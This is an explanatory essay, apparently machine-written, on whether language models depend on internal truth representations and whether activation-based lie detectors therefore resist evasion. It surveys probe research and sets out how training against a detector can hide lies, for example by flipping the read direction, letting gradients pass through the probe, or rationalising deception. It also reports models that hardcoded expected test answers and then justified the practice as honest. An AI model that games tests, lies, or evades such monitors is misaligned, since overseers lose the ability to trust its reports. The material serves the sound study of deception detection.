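# The argument that language models need their truth representations, so hiding them must degrade reasoning

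## What is a truth representation, and how does a lie detector read it?

A lie detector for a language model is a method for judging whether the model is asserting something it takes to be false. Some detectors use only the text, for example by giving the transcript to a second model. Others use the numbers the model computes while producing the text, in the hope of detecting lies that the text alone doesn't reveal. Below, "lie detector" means the second kind.

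Such a detector is useful only if the internal signal it reads doesn't change. Training could change the signal without stopping the lying, especially if developers reward a model for passing the detector. One argument for trusting these detectors anyway is that the model's reasoning depends on the same internal record of truth that the detector reads, so the model could not distort the record without damaging its reasoning. To judge that argument, we need a rough idea of what the record looks like and how a detector reads it.

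### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

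The layers exchange information through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them erases it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can pass different information through different parts of the space.

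An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer and one token position. In LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, each activation has 4,096 entries.

A truth representation is any pattern in a model's activations that tracks whether the model believes a statement is true. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a common operational test of belief, which counts as a model's belief whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. Under this definition, a model that believes a popular error and repeats it is mistaken but not lying. The simplest truth representation would be a truth direction, a single direction in activation space along which activations for true statements lie further than those for false ones.

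### Building a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, here truth, from a model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and record an activation for each. They take this activation from one layer, usually near the middle of the network, and one position, often the last token or the full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole statement. Then they fit a direction that separates the activations of true statements from those of false ones.

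The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones: *d* = *μ*(true) − *μ*(false). A new activation *x* gets the score *d·x*, the sum of the products of matching entries. Logistic regression instead fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that 1/(1 + e^−(*w·x* + *b*)) is as close as possible to 1 on true statements and 0 on false ones.

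Two dimensions are enough to show how these differ. Take four invented statements:

| Statement | Activation | Score *d·x* | Activation after ablating *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, short | (2, 3) | 10 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| True, long | (4, 3) | 14 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| False, short | (0, 1) | 2 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| False, long | (2, 1) | 6 | (0.5, −0.5) |

The true statements average (3, 3) and the false ones (1, 1), so *d* = (2, 2). The point midway between the averages scores 8, and with that as the threshold, the probe classifies all four statements correctly. Logistic regression also classifies all four correctly, but it uses a different direction. On cleanly separable data it tends towards the boundary with the widest gap, which here lies between 1 and 3 on the second coordinate, so it gives no weight to the first. A fifth statement with activation (4, 1.5) scores 11 under difference in means,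 which classifies it as true. Logistic regression classifies it as false because its second coordinate, 1.5, is below the boundary of 2.

The two methods disagree because, in these numbers, truth lies along (1, 1) and sentence length along (1, 0). Logistic regression reads truth more cleanly because its score ignores length, but the direction it returns is not the one along which the model writes truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes this weakness. It reports that on larger models the two methods were about equally accurate, but the difference-in-means directions had more influence on the models' answers.

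Ablation and steering are two ways to find out whether a direction has such influence. Ablating *d* means subtracting from each activation *x* the part that lies along *d*, which is (*x·d*/*d·d*)*d*. The last column of the table shows that each true statement then has the same activation as a false one, so no probe of any kind could separate them. Ablating the logistic-regression direction does much less, since it leaves first coordinates of 2 and 4 for the true statements and 0 and 2 for the false ones. Steering adds a vector to an activation. Adding *d* to the activation of the short false statement changes it to (2, 3), the same as that of the short true one. In a real model, researchers make the change partway through the computation, let the later layers run, and see whether the output changes.

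A probe returns a score, and flipping the sign of a truth probe's score turns it into a lie detector. The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random lie above a random honest answer. Suppose two lies score 9 and 5 for suspicion and two honest answers score 6 and 1. The lie scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Some detectors fall well below 0.5, which means they systematically score honest answers as more suspicious than lies. AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still have no good threshold for flagging lies.

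### How researchers found truth directions

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and it did so with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that the classifier failed on statements containing the word "not". It had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth in its training data but not elsewhere.

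To settle the matter with cleaner data, Marks and Tegmark used fixed templates to write simple, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, then added negated and compound versions. In LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the internal representations of true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters along their main axes of variation. The direction from false to true sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "*x* is larger than *y*" and "*x* is smaller than *y*" had opposite directions, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they had the same direction.

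Their better evidence is that the probes transfer between topics. In both models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, and the two topics share no obvious surface feature. The authors also tested whether the probes were just detecting how probable a text is, since true sentences are often more probable than false ones. They used negations, where this relation reverses. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. Probes trained on likely and unlikely non-factual text did worse than chance on such negations, so the models represent something relevant to truth beyond plausibility. Because the statements were so uncontroversial, though, the authors could not separate "true" from similar properties like "commonly believed".

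Why negation had caused so much trouble became clear a year later. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, modelled the activation of a statement as

*a* ≈ *μ* + *τ t*(G) + *τ p t*(P)

where *μ* is the average for the topic, *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction *t*(G) points from false to true in every case. The polarity-sensitive direction *t*(P) points from false to true for affirmative statements and the opposite way for negated ones.

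For example, suppose *μ* is zero, *t*(G) = (1, 0) and *t*(P) = (0, 1). True and false affirmative statements are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and true and false negated statements are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction (2, 2), so it scores every negated statement 0, whether true or false. If the training data also includes the negated statements, the direction becomes (2, 0), which points the same way as *t*(G) and classifies all four kinds of statement correctly.

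In LLaMA3-8B, the estimated *t*(G) separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. Along *t*(P), the AUROC was near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones, as the two-direction model predicts. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in models of the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA2 families, and they found no significant third dimension when they added compound sentences or German translations.

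Two dimensions do not capture the whole truth representation. When the researchers removed both directions from the activations for statements about cities, a newly trained probe could still separate true statements from false ones, using features specific to that topic. They claim only that the truth subspace is *at least* two-dimensional. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found consistent truth directions in some models but not in others, with clearer representations in the more capable models.

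### Truth and deception are different targets

A truth probe estimates whether the model represents a statement as true, which is different from whether the model is deceiving someone. A model writing a flat-earther's dialogue for a novel produces sentences it represents as false without deceiving anyone, and a carefully chosen true sentence can mislead. Marks and Tegmark exclude both deception and obedience from what they mean by truth. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, the statement is false even though the model followed the instruction.

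Which of these a probe learns depends on its training data, and its name is not a reliable guide. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes that differ mostly in their training data. Truth probes learn from true and false statements. A well-known deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues learns from true scientific facts, each placed once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The facts are true in both conditions, so the probe cannot use their truth to tell the conditions apart. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude that such instruction pairs capture deceptive intent rather than content. In their experiments, the choice of prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance.

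This distinction matters for the argument that hiding truth representations must degrade reasoning. A model plausibly needs a record of what is true to answer questions well, but it is much less obvious that it needs a record that it is currently deceiving someone. Evidence that the model uses truth features to answer questions therefore does not automatically show that a deception probe is reliable.

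A truth probe can catch lies if the lie is a plainly false statement and the probe reads the right place. Bürger and colleagues trained a probe only on simple facts, then tested it on role-play, such as an estate agent with a sales target who knows of a termite problem. It classified 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies with 94% accuracy. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, likewise found that probes transferred well from single statements to short conversations ending in a falsehood, but poorly when the conversation continued after the falsehood. They call any falsehood a "lie", and they wrote the conversations in advance instead of having the models produce them, so their results concern only whether statements are true.

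Lies about what a model knows fit neither target neatly. Al Zami and colleagues studied cases in which Llama-3.3-70B, another of Meta's models, replied "I do not know the answer." Of these replies, 78 were lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew, and 112 were honest. Because the wording is the same, a detector must pick up what the model knows about the question. The researchers therefore compared questions that a model can answer with questions that nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. The resulting direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third.

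### Where detection stands

Current detectors do very well on the easier tests. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a logistic-regression probe that reads the last token of each honest or deceptive response from a one-billion-parameter model.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a harder and broader test. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, evaluated detectors on 31 open models, the largest with about a trillion parameters. When the authors prompted the models to lie, detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones. The authors then trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief that the user is female, and kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it believed otherwise. They graded detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and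 the share of honest answers passed, for which 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 (AUROC 0.91) | 0.52 (AUROC 0.75) |
| Probe reading the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 (AUROC 0.87) | 0.65 (AUROC 0.75) |

The AUROC of 0.75 in the last column means that the activations still carried a usable signal about the trained lies, but the alarm threshold, set on ordinary answers, was in the wrong place. Thresholds have caused problems elsewhere too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but Cooney and colleagues found that correcting a calibration error in the released code reduced this to 73.2%.

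Training data is part of the problem, and better data helps. von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the instructions required a wrong answer, and their probe reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on falsehoods from role-played characters such as conspiracy theorists. They still judge current lie detectors "far from reliable", and the strictest results support that judgment. When Al Zami and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they tested this way caught half of the lies on any model.

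## What exactly does the load-bearing argument claim?

The load-bearing argument takes its name from the claim that a model's later computation depends on its truth representations. It has five premises:

1. The model represents truth because knowing what is true helps it with its tasks.
2. Its later computation reads that representation.
3. The lie detector reads the same representation.
4. A model that keeps lying can escape the detector only by altering the representation.
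5. No equally good substitute is cheaply available.

The conclusion is that concealment, a change in the activations that lowers the detector's score while the lying continues, costs the model ability.

An invented case shows why the argument needs all of them. A model runs a warehouse and tells a customer that a part is in stock, although the records show that it isn't. The model must then decide whether to reorder the part. One entry in its activations is +1 if "the part is in stock" is true and −1 if it is false, and the detector reads this entry. Training against the detector flips the entry from −1 to +1, so the detector misses the lie. What happens to the reordering depends on what the later layers read:

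| What the later layers read | Does the model reorder the part? |
|---|---|
| The flipped entry, which is the only record of the fact | No |
| A second entry, both before and after training | Yes |
| The flipped entry before training, a second entry afterwards | Yes |

Reasoning degrades as predicted only in the first row. In the second row, the detector reads something that tracks the truth but that nothing else depends on, so premise 3 is false. In the third, the detector reads the entry that the model used, but the model can use a substitute, so premise 5 is false. In both cases the model still has the information that the part is out of stock. A fact's usefulness favors preserving the information during training, but not the particular pattern that a detector has learned to read.

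Premise 4 can fail as well. *The Deception Problem* (2026), a newsletter from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a coding environment in which models learned to cheat by hardcoding the answers that the tests expected instead of solving the problem. When the researchers penalised models for triggering a lie detector, the models could learn to write convincing justifications for why hardcoding was honest. A model that does this changes the detector's input by changing the text, and may not need to change how it encodes truth.

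### What it takes for a model to use a representation

Some philosophers also treat a model's use of a representation as part of what makes it a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence means that they fit together logically and stay the same when statements are reworded. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across topics. Use means that the model tends to rely on the representation, in a role appropriate for a belief, when it produces its output.

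Researchers can test whether a model uses a truth representation by ablating or steering it. If the model does use it, the model's behaviour should get worse in the expected way. In one of the paper's examples, a person is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model should recommend the umbrella. If it recommends the newspaper after researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, that is evidence that it uses the representation.

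The test is harder to apply to truth than to grammar. After "People", a model should predict "are", and if researchers edit the representation from plural to singular, it should predict "is". A truth representation has no such fixed effect on the output. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs would help a model either inform or deceive, but its output would differ in the two cases. If editing a truth representation has no effect on one task, that task may not have depended on it.

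Being load-bearing is similar to being used as a belief, but they are not the same. If a direction encodes both truth and some grammatical feature, removing it could ruin the model's sentences. That would make the direction load-bearing, but it would not show that the model used it as a belief. The use criterion also doesn't settle premise 5, because a model can use one representation while having another that could replace it.

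The argument also risks being true only by definition. If a representation counts as a belief only when the model uses it, then belief representations are automatically load-bearing. But a given detector may not be reading one of them. High accuracy can't settle this, since the detector might be reading a property like "commonly believed" instead.

### FAR.AI's two reasons

FAR.AI's deception team made the argument in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, a statement it published in March 2026. The team compares detectors that read activations with monitors that read only text. It argues that "typical reinforcement learning training" would defeat the text monitors more easily, even though activations can change readily under direct optimisation, and gives two reasons.

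The first is that internal representations "appear to be load-bearing". The team thinks a model has difficulty learning entirely new representations in post-training (premise 5), and that suppressing the existing ones tends to hurt its capabilities (premises 1 and 2). Elsewhere in the statement, the team argues that a model probably needs a stored record of the truth to lie strategically.

This claim is modest, since the team says only that activation-based detectors are harder to evade than text monitors, and only under typical training. It also leaves premise 3 unsettled. The team grants that a probe can pick out the wrong representation, and that linear probes can extract only features that the model represents linearly. And the difficulty of learning *new* representations doesn't hinder a model that already holds the same fact in two places, like the one in the third row of the table.

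FAR.AI's second reason is that typical training puts less pressure on internal features than on outputs. This is a separate argument, and the mathematics of training shows why. Let *s*(*a*) be the detector's suspicion score for an activation *a*, and let *θ* be the model's weights. Suppose developers add *λs*(*a*) to the loss that training minimises, where *λ* sets the size of the penalty, and let the gradient pass through the detector. The gradient then contains the term

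*λ* · (∂*s*/∂*a*) · (∂*a*/∂*θ*)

For a linear detector with *s* = *w·a*, the middle factor is *w*. Training therefore pushes the activations directly away from the direction the detector reads.

Policy-gradient methods, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, work differently. The model samples a reply *y* and receives a reward *R*, which may include a penalty for a high suspicion score. The weights then change in proportion to

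*R* · ∂log *p*(*y*)/∂*θ*

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model gave to the reply. Here the detector's score is just part of a number. It makes the whole reply more or less likely in future, but contains no information about which change in the activations would have lowered the score. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, an essay that credits the point to Taufeeque and colleagues, calls the two kinds of pressure direct and indirect.

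All of this holds whether or not truth is useful to the model. Even if no later layer used the feature that the detector reads, policy-gradient training would not directly push the model to change it.

*No, Detached Linear Probes Won't Save Us* argues, in reply to this kind of reasoning, that weak pressure can still add up. If a model ever samples a reply that earns more reward and escapes the detector, training reinforces both the reply and the internal pattern that produced it. Reinforcement learning can therefore reach the same end point, undetected lying, by a different route. On this view, the detector is safe only if it is so good that the model never samples a reply that evades it.

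The reply is right that indirect pressure isn't zero, so how much it matters has to be tested. Early results favour FAR.AI. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that Fel and colleagues found that a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable afterwards, even when training used its score, as long as no gradient passed through it. FAR.AI also reports a "surprising lack of optimization against probes" in its own reinforcement-learning experiments.

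However, these results support the weak-pressure argument and are little evidence that models need their truth representations. A representation that survives gentle pressure might be one the model needs, or one that training had no reason to change. To tell which, researchers have to apply pressure directly to the representation and measure what the model loses. *The Deception Problem* reports a more hopeful result, that models stayed honest when the researchers set high penalties for detected lies and limited how far the model could move from an honest original, but it has the same problem. The limit on movement itself discourages any new encoding, whether or not the model needs the old one.

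### Earlier forms of the argument

The idea of a lie detector for AI came before the argument that such a detector would be hard to fool. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagined a detector that would work somewhat like a brain scan, by finding mismatches between a system's statements and its beliefs. They did not assume that it would keep working after training, because a system that could earn more reward by lying freely would have an incentive to get round honesty checks, and might become hard to interpret as a result.

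They also described a way to pass the check without hiding anything. Training that rewards both honesty and a false statement can produce a system that believes the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". FAR.AI's coding models may be a mild example. According to the newsletter, models that learned to hardcode also came to believe that hardcoding was honest.

A system that needs the truth should perform worse when it is deluded, much as the load-bearing argument predicts for concealment, but Evans and colleagues saw how the harm to the system could stay small. A developer could deploy it where its delusions misled users "while causing minimal problems for the AI system itself", and this would be especially easy if the system's beliefs could change temporarily, on demand.

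Something closer to the present argument appeared in 2023, in a comment on *AI #32*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz. The commenter argued that reading a model's activations should be more robust than reading its text. In the commenter's view, a model in training can learn which replies get caught, but without access to its own activations it would struggle to change the link between its "thinking" and getting caught. The commenter added that since lying means believing one thing and asserting another, the activations should contain a physical trace of the difference.

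Mowshowitz replied that every use of a detector, including to decide which models to keep and which to shut down, adds pressure to defeat it. He expected AI systems to find the evasions people use, such as avoiding inconvenient knowledge, believing the falsehood, or not thinking of the statement as a lie. He also doubted that a pattern in current models would hold in future ones.

The commenter's answer explains the idea behind premise 1. Even people who deceive themselves usually keep track of the truth somewhere, because they need it to anticipate what will happen. Someone who claims to have an invisible dragon in the garage is ready to explain, before anyone throws flour to reveal its outline, that flour passes through it.

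The commenter then suggested using logical consistency to find a model's beliefs. A model that gives a statement a 90% chance of being true should give its negation 10%, and few other things in a model should follow this pattern, so researchers could search its activations for a representation that does. Beliefs should be consistent whatever form they take, so the search might work even in an unfamiliar model. But the commenter expected it to work only to the extent that nobody had trained the model to hide its beliefs, and warned that "all bets may be off" if training penalised legible beliefs.

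That limit was sensible because a model can keep its beliefs consistent in a form that the search doesn't cover. The search can also find the wrong thing, since Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a record of what most Westerners believe could pass a consistency test. Consistency may help researchers find a truth representation, but it gives no reason to think that changing the representation's form would make the model perform worse.

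The same thread contained the weak-pressure argument. The commenter quoted the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, whose intuition was that a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so its deception might be easy to detect from its internals even if its outputs revealed nothing. But Nanda also raised the possibility that a model could deceive out of habit, without having a deceptive thought when it acts.

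### How strong is the conclusion?

People who say that a model can't hide its truth representations may mean any of four things, and different evidence would refute each:

| Strength | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | No training can hide a model's lies from the detector | One successful concealment |
| Always costly | Every successful concealment lowers ability | One concealment with no loss on any task |
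| Costly where truth matters | Concealment lowers ability on tasks that need the hidden facts | A concealing model that still does those tasks well |
| Unlikely | Ordinary training rarely produces concealment, whatever it would cost | Frequent concealment in ordinary training |

The five premises can't establish that concealment is impossible, because premise 5 rules out only easy substitutes. Even the optimistic 2023 commenter accepted that a model could in principle conceal its representations of truth. FAR.AI's first reason supports a weaker version of the claim that concealment is "always costly", since suppression only "tends to" hurt. Its second reason supports the claim that concealment is "unlikely".

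How researchers should look for a loss in performance depends on whether the loss is general or confined to certain tasks. The warehouse model with a single record fails to reorder one part, but might do as well as before on a standard exam. An unchanged average score on general benchmarks would count against a general loss, but would not rule out a loss on tasks that use the hidden fact.

How much concealment degrades performance also affects whether training discourages it. Suppose an honest reply earns a reward of 0.6 in training and a lie earns 1, with a penalty of 0.5 if the detector catches it. A detected lie then earns 0.5, which is less than honesty earns. If concealment reduces the reward by *c*, a concealed lie earns 1 − *c*, which is more than honesty earns whenever *c* is below 0.4. So even if concealment always reduces the reward, training can still favour it when the reward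 for lying is high enough.

The term *c* includes only lost ability that training rewards. If hiding facts makes the model worse only at tasks outside its training, *c* is zero and training does not discourage the hiding, although users may suffer from the lost ability later. The load-bearing argument therefore protects a detector during training only if the training tasks depend on the facts that the model would hide.

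The "unlikely" version avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that hiding truth representations degrades reasoning. It could justify using a detector to monitor ordinary training, or even including the detector's score in the reward. But it gives no reason to trust the detector once developers let gradients pass through it, or once someone deliberately trains a model to defeat it.

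## Why would a model trained to predict text represent truth at all?

The argument's first premise is that truth is useful to a model. But a language model first learns to predict human writing, and people write many false things. On a conspiracy forum, the best prediction after "The moon landing was" may be "faked". Training penalises the model for failing to predict the writer's words, whether or not the writer was right. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) points out that this stage of training puts "no direct pressure" on a model to represent truth, although post-training adds other rewards.

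### Can prediction reward truth indirectly?

Some critics conclude that language models cannot track truth at all. In 2021 Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots" that stitch words together without reference to their meaning. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a model only predicts which words are likely to come next, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true.

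*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues that representing truth can be a means of predicting text well, even if prediction is the model's only goal. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, a model that knows some chemistry should be better at predicting a chemistry textbook.

Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that representing truth must help. In some models of evolution, selection favours agents that misjudge the payoffs of a strategic interaction, and in others it is better not to learn from the environment at all. They therefore conclude that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". They also leave open whether the quantities a model uses to predict text can be true or false.

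There is good evidence that prediction can make a model represent more than word patterns. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But the moves in an Othello game determine where the pieces are, so knowing the position always helps to predict the next legal move. Knowing the facts is a less reliable help in predicting ordinary text, because writers often disagree about them.

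### What happens when the training data disagree

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training favours correct answers when wrong ones are equally common. Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem.

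Krestnikov measured the probability a model assigned to the correct solution as a share of the total it assigned to that solution and every possible error. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would have a share of 50%. At 86 million parameters, the share was 59.0% when the errors were random, but only 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. The same contrast appeared in models of up to three billion parameters.

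These models favoured the correct solution when the errors were unpredictable, but mostly not when the errors followed a rule. They did favour the correct answers over one false rule, an exception for which Krestnikov has no explanation. The models are small and the data are artificial, so the result may not carry over to large models. Still, it is a reason to doubt that prediction favours truth over popular misconceptions, which also tend to be consistent.

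A model can represent truth without preferring it, though. In Krestnikov's data, the same problem comes before both the correct and the incorrect solution, so the model can't tell which to expect. Real texts often contain clues about their reliability. A model that picks up those clues could predict true statements in reliable texts and false ones in unreliable texts, but to do so it would have to distinguish true statements from false ones.

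### The gain from knowing whether a text is reliable

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues build on this idea in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025). Their "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" is that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also call the Earth flat.

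A small example shows what a model gains by noticing this. Suppose half of all texts are reliable and always give the correct capital of a country. The other half name a city chosen at random from four, one of which is correct. The model has memorised the capitals and must predict which city each text names. Its cross-entropy loss, in bits, is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the city that appears.

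If the model can't tell which kind of text it is reading, its best prediction gives the correct capital a probability of 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 and each of the other cities 0.125. Its loss is

−0.625 log₂ 0.625 − 3 × 0.125 log₂ 0.125 ≈ 1.55 bits

Now suppose an earlier sentence shows whether the text is reliable. In a reliable text, the model can give the correct capital a probability of 1, for a loss of zero. In an unreliable text, it gives each of the four cities a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits. The average loss is 1 bit, so knowing whether the text is reliable saves 0.55 bits.

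The saving shrinks when nearly all texts are reliable, because the model then loses little by assuming that they all are:

| Share of reliable texts | Loss without knowing (bits) | Loss when knowing (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.55 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Ravfogel and colleagues derive the general result. If a share *ρ* of texts is reliable, then as the number of possible answers grows, the saving approaches

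*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

This is 1 bit when half of the texts are reliable and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

All of these figures assume that the truth of the earlier sentence determines whether the next capital comes from a reliable source. If it is only a weak clue, most of the reduction in loss disappears. Suppose the next capital comes from a reliable source 60% of the time after a true sentence and 40% of the time after a false one, with true and false sentences equally common. The loss then falls from 1.549 to 1.531 bits, a reduction of less than 0.02 bits.

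It is hard to say how strong the clue is in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled whether each mentioned event happened. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article both had this label in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. The pattern is real but a very weak clue, since on these figures one mention's label carries only about 0.0003 bits of information about another's.

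The labels also measure something slightly different from falsehood, because an event counts as false if the text indicates that it did not happen. "The bomb did not explode" therefore contains a "false" event even when the sentence is true. The clustering shows that denials tend to appear together, which is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than a clustering of false claims would be.

### How a one-layer transformer learns to separate true from false

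To test whether a model would learn to use such a pattern, Ravfogel and colleagues built a transformer with a single attention layer and no feed-forward part. Each training example has four tokens, two subjects each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Germany, Berlin". With probability *ρ* both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random, and nothing else in the example indicates which kind it is.

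In the simplest version, the attention layer averages the tokens it has read so far with equal weights. Training changes only one matrix, which determines the vector that each token contributes to the average. After training, "France" contributes its memorised answer, Paris, and subtracts France. "Paris" does the opposite, contributing France and subtracting Paris. If each name stands for a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, the contributions of the first two tokens add up as follows:

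| Text | Sum of the contributions | Length |
|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0 | 0 |
| France, Rome | (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome) | 2 |

A true statement cancels out and a false one leaves a remainder, here of length 2. Normalisation then divides the whole activation by its length. If the rest of the activation has length 1 and is at right angles to the remainder, the total length is 1 after a true statement and √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24 after a false one. Normalisation therefore leaves the rest of the activation at length 1 in the true case and shrinks it to 0.45 in the false case, and a linear probe can read the difference.

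Before normalisation, no linear probe can separate the true statements from the false ones. Each token contributes a fixed vector, so a probe's scores for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" add up to the same total as its scores for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". The probe therefore can't put both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it.

The cancellation also helps the model predict the second attribute. After "France, Paris, Germany", the two Paris terms cancel and Berlin stands out. After "France, Rome, Germany", Paris and Berlin have equal scores, and dividing by the greater length makes the model less confident in both. This lower confidence reduces its loss because the attribute that follows a false statement is random.

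The argument that models need their truth representations depends on this sort of link between truth and later computation. But in the proof that a linear probe can read truth in this model, the probe uses an entry that marks the token's position, which the model's output step ignores. Deleting that entry after normalisation would make the probe fail without changing any of the model's predictions.

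### Facts first, truth later

The researchers then trained a version whose attention and token vectors could also change, using 512 subjects and making 99% of the examples true. It learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches of examples, the model had memorised the facts, and it gave the correct second attribute a probability of nearly 1 even after a false first statement. A linear probe began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. Around the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false statement, which reduced its loss. The order makes sense, since the model can't compare a statement with a memorised answer until it has memorised one.

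In the first phase, before it had any linear encoding of truth, the model predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of true examples. If later training removed that encoding, the model might return to something like the first phase. It would still recall facts well but would be too confident when reading unreliable text. A standard test of factual knowledge might miss this narrow loss.

This version never learned to separate true from false when every training example was true, as expected if the encoding develops because it reduces the loss. The simplest version, with its fixed attention, did learn to do so from true examples alone. The cancellation probably helps there by removing Paris before the model has to predict Berlin. A truth encoding can therefore appear as a by-product, even when the training data contain no falsehoods.

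### Checks in more realistic models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary English sentences and small transformers that included feed-forward layers. They paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, and the models again memorised first and developed a linear truth encoding later. Each model was trained on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show that one encoding would work across several topics.

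They also tested models trained on ordinary text. When two false sentences came before a statement about which language someone speaks, LLaMA3-8B assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true sentences. Steering along a truth direction tended to raise that probability again. Large models therefore seem to adjust to unreliable text, although the test doesn't measure how often this helps them predict ordinary text.

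The closest check on the two phases used Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each copy a series of facts in which the earlier statements were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model recalled the final fact, how well a probe could tell whether the earlier statements were true, and how much less certain the model's predictions were after false statements. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a prediction spreads its probability over more words.

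| Training step | Facts recalled | Probe AUROC | Extra entropy after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Recall rises fastest early on, and the extra entropy keeps growing after recall has slowed. But the phases overlap much more than in the small model, perhaps because new facts keep appearing throughout Pythia's training. The mechanism also seems to differ, because the truth signal in Pythia builds up gradually over many layers and the researchers found no sign that normalisation creates it. They present their mechanism as one of several ways the signal could arise.

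### Does ordinary text require a record of truth?

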